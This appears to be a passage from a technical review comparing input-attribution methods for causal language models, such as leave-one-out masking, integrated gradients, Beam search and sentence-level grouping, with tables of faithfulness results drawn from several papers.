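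When the response is held fixed, its early tokens can reveal what the masking hid. Suppose the response to a question about France is "Paris, the capital of France". Masking "France" in the prompt might lower the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.01, but the last word of the response stays likely because the model can infer it from "Paris". Nearly all of the effect appears at the first token, so a score computed only for the last one would wrongly make the masked word look unimportant.

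### Combining scores over output tokens

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so adding up an input token's signed scores over the output tokens gives its score for the whole response. This holds for leave-one-out (LOO) because the drop in the response's log-probability is the total of the drops for each output token. It also holds for input times gradient and integrated gradients, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives.

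Adding absolute scores across output tokens can overstate a prompt token's effect on the whole response. If masking a prompt token lowers the log-probability of one output token by 1 and raises that of the next by 1, the signed scores add up to 0, which is the correct change for the response, but the absolute scores add up to 2. Adding the signed scores before taking the absolute value avoids this error.

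*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) points out that even a correct sum covers only the prompt's direct influence and leaves out influence that passes through the model's own earlier output. Suppose a maths problem has two sentences, A and B. The model writes an intermediate step based on A, then an answer that depends 70% on that step and 30% on B. Scoring the answer against the prompt alone gives all the credit to B. The paper's method, CAGE, credits A with the 70% that came through the intermediate step.

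CAGE improved all five scores that Walker and Ewetz tried, in each of 120 masking comparisons. But it first sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1, so the result cannot show which sentences counted against the answer. They also tried keeping the negative values, but found that these could flip sign repeatedly along the chain and erase the influence of important sentences.

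### Hiding words from a causal model

RoBERTa has a mask token because it learned to fill in missing words. Causal models learn to continue complete text, so their ordinary training doesn't teach them what a placeholder means. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in terms of probability, explaining that a causal model directly provides the probability of a response given a full prompt, but not given a prompt with one unknown token.

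Researchers use several substitutes, none of which has the status of a trained mask token.

| Substitute | What the model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text of ordinary tokens | Neighbouring words join up and later words move |
| End-of-text marker | A familiar token in an odd place | The marker normally means that a document is over |
| Zeroed embedding | An empty vector in the same position | Ordinary text never produces one |
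| Soft perturbation | Texts with embeddings zeroed at random, according to the scores | The sizes of the scores affect how much text remains |
| Likely words, averaged | Many complete texts | Predictable words score near zero |
| Redaction marker and instruction | Text with visible gaps and a note that explains them | The model may not follow the note |

Other tokens still attend to a token's position after its embedding is set to zero. In Llama's first layer, the zero vector gets an attention score of 0, which the softmax turns into a positive weight. This leaves less attention for the remaining words.

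Shilpika and colleagues average over replacement words, as input marginalisation does, but they use Bayes' rule to get the weights from the model under study. A candidate's weight is proportional to its probability given the earlier words, multiplied by the probability of the later words once the candidate is in place. Suppose only "hot" and "cold" could fill a gap before "air balloons". Given the earlier words, "hot" has a probability of 0.1 and "cold" 0.9, but the later words have a probability of 0.009 after "hot" and 0.00001 after "cold". The products are 0.0009 and 0.000009, so "hot" gets a weight of 99%.

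Their score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability with the actual token and its average probability over all candidates. It is signed, and is negative when the response would be more likely on average with other tokens. Like input marginalisation, it gives predictable words a score near zero. If the actual token has weight q, the average is at least q times the response's probability with that token, so the score cannot exceed −log q, which is 0.01 for "hot".

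The redaction approach replaces a word with a marker such as "REDACTED" and adds a note to the prompt that some of the text is missing. It needs no access to the embeddings, and ordinary text includes some redacted documents. However, the unmasked prompt must include the same note, or the score will mix the note's effect with that of the missing word. The model might also treat a redacted word as a sign that the text is sensitive. None of the four comparisons below used this approach, so they cannot show whether it works better than deletion or zeroing.

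### How score sizes distort soft tests

Soft tests use the sizes of the scores as well as their ranking. They turn each score into a probability, so the scores must lie between 0 and 1. The soft sufficiency test keeps token i with probability s<sub>i</sub>, its score, and otherwise zeroes its embedding. The soft comprehensiveness test keeps the token with probability 1 − s<sub>i</sub>.

The test then compares the model's next-token probabilities for the original text (p<sub>v</sub>) and the altered text (p′<sub>v</sub>) using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap:

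D = √( ½ Σ<sub>v</sub> (√p<sub>v</sub> − √p′<sub>v</sub>)² )

With D<sub>0</sub> as the distance when every embedding is zero, the two measures are

soft sufficiency = max(0, D<sub>0</sub> − D) / D<sub>0</sub>

soft comprehensiveness = D / D<sub>0</sub>

Higher is better for both. The distance has no direction, so a change that makes the answer more likely counts as much as one that makes it less likely.

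Using Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB film reviews, Huang and Chan show that these measures favor methods that give large scores as well as those that give accurate ones. This is because a method with a high average score keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test and removes more of it in the comprehensiveness test. Grad-ELLM is their own method. Value zeroing is the closest of these scores to LOO because it hides one token at a time inside the model's attention layers.

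| Score | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness | Tokens kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 0.013 | 62 |
| Random | 0.132 | 0.005 | 80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.005 | 18 |
| Plain gradient | 0.087 | 0.006 | 21 |
| Input times gradient | 0.086 | 0.006 | 19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.032 | 0.004 | 8 |

Random scores came second on sufficiency because they kept more than four times as many tokens as integrated gradients.

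### Equalising the retained information

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α and choosing α separately for each method and text, so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ s<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup> = π, for a text of m tokens

Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Both rank the tokens identically, but the original test keeps 1.34 tokens on average for the first method and 2 for the second. With π = 0.5, the correction takes the square root of the first method's scores, which makes them equal to the second method's, and leaves the second method's scores unchanged. The two methods then get the same result, as they should.

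They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, average the results over 15 random draws at each value, and report the area under the resulting curve.

The correction fails for scores of exactly 0, because 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. If a method sets half the tokens to 0, for instance by clipping negative scores, its average score cannot exceed 0.5. Its average then cannot match those of other methods at the higher targets, where Huang and Chan found that most methods began to beat random scores.

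The correction also does not make the altered text resemble natural text, because each random draw still consists of intact and zeroed embeddings, as in an ordinary masking test. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their altered inputs may differ from natural text.

### How the scores rank after the correction

Huang and Chan tested three models on film reviews (IMDB and SST2), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and two writing tasks. For the writing tasks, they evaluated every fifth output token and averaged the results. The averages for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, are:

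| Score | Corrected sufficiency | Corrected comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Input times gradient | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Value zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Every method beats random scores on sufficiency, and the gradient scores are almost tied. On comprehensiveness, value zeroing matches random scores, while integrated gradients and input times gradient do slightly worse.

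Grad-ELLM combines gradients with the similarities that the model computes in its attention layers, then sets negative results to zero. It has the best average comprehensiveness on the two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with 0.919 on one and 0.520 on the other. However, Huang and Chan tuned the number of layers it uses on the same measures, separately for each model and dataset, while they ran most of the other methods with default settings.

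The figure of 0.919 also depends heavily on BoolQ, where the model's results range from 1.56 to 2.40. A value above 1 means that partly zeroed text changed the output more than fully zeroed text did. Without BoolQ, value zeroing, a masking score, has the highest average at 0.57, and Grad-ELLM and input times gradient both average 0.55. With BoolQ, input times gradient averages 0.878 and value zeroing 0.766, so including this one dataset reverses their order.

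Huang and Chan also ran deletion and insertion tests, which depend only on the ranking and so come closer to the test used on RoBERTa. They removed or restored 5% of the tokens at a time and measured how likely the answer was to flip. These are averages over IMDB, SST2 and BoolQ:

| Score | Deletion, Llama (higher is better) | Deletion, Mistral | Insertion, Llama (lower is better) | Insertion, Mistral |
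|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.150 | 0.162 |
| Input times gradient | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.144 | 0.142 |
| Plain gradient | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.252 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| Random | 0.231 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 0.224 |

Value zeroing beats all three gradient scores on deletion with both models, which agrees with the classifier ranking. Its lead comes from the film reviews. On BoolQ the order reverses, and on Llama value zeroing gets 0.249 while input times gradient gets 0.296. On insertion, the gradient scores mostly do better.

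The paper does not state whether these gradient scores are signed or absolute, so its results cannot confirm or refute the poor performance of signed input times gradient on RoBERTa.

### Masking whole sentences

Walker and Ewetz compared integrated gradients with a direct form of sentence-level LOO, which replaces each prompt sentence in turn with end-of-text markers and records the fall in the response's log-probability. To test the scores, they masked sentences in order of importance, using the same markers, and measured the area under the curve of the response's probability. Without CAGE, LOO beat integrated gradients in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

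This result is probably the best support for the classifier ranking in generative models, but the score and the test both involve hiding the same units with the same marker. One of the three datasets allows a more independent check, because Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into its maths problems. They measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences whose score came within 50% of an equal share.

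| Model | Masking test, integrated gradients (lower is better) | Masking test, sentence masking | Coverage, integrated gradients (higher is better) | Coverage, sentence masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | **0.257** | 0.289 | **0.551** | 0.237 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.429 | **0.285** | 0.160 | **0.262** |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.310 | **0.238** | **0.382** | 0.191 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.204 | **0.195** | **0.582** | 0.230 |

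Sentence masking scores best on three models in the masking test, and integrated gradients scores best on three in the coverage test. The coverage test is also biased, because it treats all relevant sentences as about equally important and so penalises a method that correctly finds one more important than the rest.

Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero in these comparisons. In a smaller experiment with 100 prompts, keeping the negative scores barely changed the masking-test result for sentence masking (from 0.241 to 0.246 on Qwen 3 8B). This is weak evidence about whether signs matter, because the test sorts sentences by "attribution magnitude", which may put strongly negative sentences near the top of the ranking.

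Context length probing, as Walker and Ewetz apply it, also replaces sentences with end-of-text markers, but it measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change. This absolute score beat the fall in log-probability in all 12 combinations. On RoBERTa, by contrast, signed LOO was well ahead of absolute LOO, although those two scores differed only in sign.

### Gradient scores on zeroed text

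Jantsch and colleagues tested gradient scores but not LOO. They zeroed either the top-ranked tokens or all the others, and measured the probability of the correct next token. A good score gives a low probability in the first case and a high one in the second, so the table shows the difference between the areas under the two curves for Llama-3.1-8B. The datasets contain factual statements to complete (Known 1000), questions about a passage (SQuAD) and film reviews (IMDB).

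| Score | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

Integrated gradients clearly beats the other two scores on all three datasets, whereas the three were close together in Huang and Chan's tests. The plain gradient does worse than random scores on SQuAD and IMDB, but on RoBERTa the gradient norm always beat random order by a wide margin, though the models were prepared differently for masking.

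The method Jantsch and colleagues propose gives signed scores. They do not state the sign convention for the three gradient scores in their main text, so a mismatch in signs could explain part of the gap.

### What seven prompts can show

Shilpika and colleagues compared their score with five others, including occlusion (another name for LOO) and input times gradient. They tested the scores on seven prompts and six models, the largest with about 1.7 billion parameters. They evaluated the results with four metrics: deletion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effects of random changes to the input.

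They published the results as plots, without a table of values, and did not say whether occlusion or input times gradient did better. They concluded that their own score was better than the others or close to them in most cases. They did not say whether the competing scores are signed.

Even precise values would not settle the ranking, because there are only seven prompts. If two scores were equally good, and so equally likely to win on any prompt, one of them would still win on all seven 1.6% of the time and on at least six 12.5% of the time. Only a win on all seven would therefore be significant at the usual 5% level. The six models give 42 results, but these are not independent, because every model gets the same prompts. Shilpika and colleagues also adapted the prompts and made some deliberately confusing, such as a question about the year Albert Einstein visited Mars.

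A small set can still show how a score behaves. A Llama model with about a billion parameters gave a rambling answer to a question about the Cassini space probe. The second half of the word "Passage" in the prompt had a negative score, and replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" produced a coherent answer. This example shows that a negative score can point to a word worth changing, but not how often it does.

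### The cost of long prompts

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, LOO takes 1,000 forward passes plus one for the full text. Beam with a width of 10 takes up to 10 × 1,000 × 1,001 / 2, or about 5 million. If one pass takes 0.05 seconds, LOO finishes in less than a minute, while Beam can take about 70 hours. On a causal model, the software can save some of this work by reusing results for positions before the masked token, since masking doesn't change them.

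Grouping the tokens into sentences makes both methods affordable. The table assumes 50 sentences of 20 tokens each.

| Method | Passes for 1,000 tokens | Passes for 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1,000 | 50 |
| LOO, re-scored after every 10% | 5,500 | 275 |
| Beam, width 10 | 5,005,000 | 12,750 |

At the same speed, Beam would then take about 11 minutes.

Masking a group directly also detects redundant words within it, such as "great" and "superb" in the invented model. LOO misses these when it masks them one at a time. Grouping does not help when the redundant words are in different sentences, and it hides opposing effects within a group, such as those of "slow" and "film".

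Gradient scores must be grouped by sentence to compare them with sentence masking, although they don't need grouping to save time. Walker and Ewetz average the token scores in each sentence, which prevents long sentences from scoring high just because they contain more tokens. Summing them is better for signed integrated gradients if the user wants to preserve completeness.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) prefer sentences for a different reason, arguing that a token is ambiguous on its own while a sentence expresses a complete thought. Their method is for commercial models that return only text, without the probabilities LOO needs. It trains a separate model to recognise which prompt sentences go with which response sentences, so it finds associations and does not measure the effect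 of removing a sentence.

### Whether the classifier ranking holds

The four comparisons neither confirm nor overturn the RoBERTa ranking as a whole.

| Finding on RoBERTa | Evidence from the generative models |
|---|---|
| Signed LOO beats gradient scores | Partly supported for related masking scores, but BoolQ, the insertion tests and the coverage test often favour gradients |
| Beam usually beats signed LOO | Untested |
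| Signed LOO and integrated gradients usually beat their absolute forms | No direct test |
| Signed input times gradient is the weakest score | Unclear, because the papers do not state the signs |
| Absolute integrated gradients and the gradient norm are close | Mixed: nearly tied in one comparison, far apart in another, with signs unstated |

None of the four used masked fine-tuning, so the models' unfamiliarity with masked text could have affected all of their masking results. A direct test would be to fine-tune a causal model on prompts with randomly masked sentences, then compare signed and absolute forms of LOO and integrated gradients, along with Beam, on the same prompts. Beam's search would be feasible at 50 sentences per prompt.
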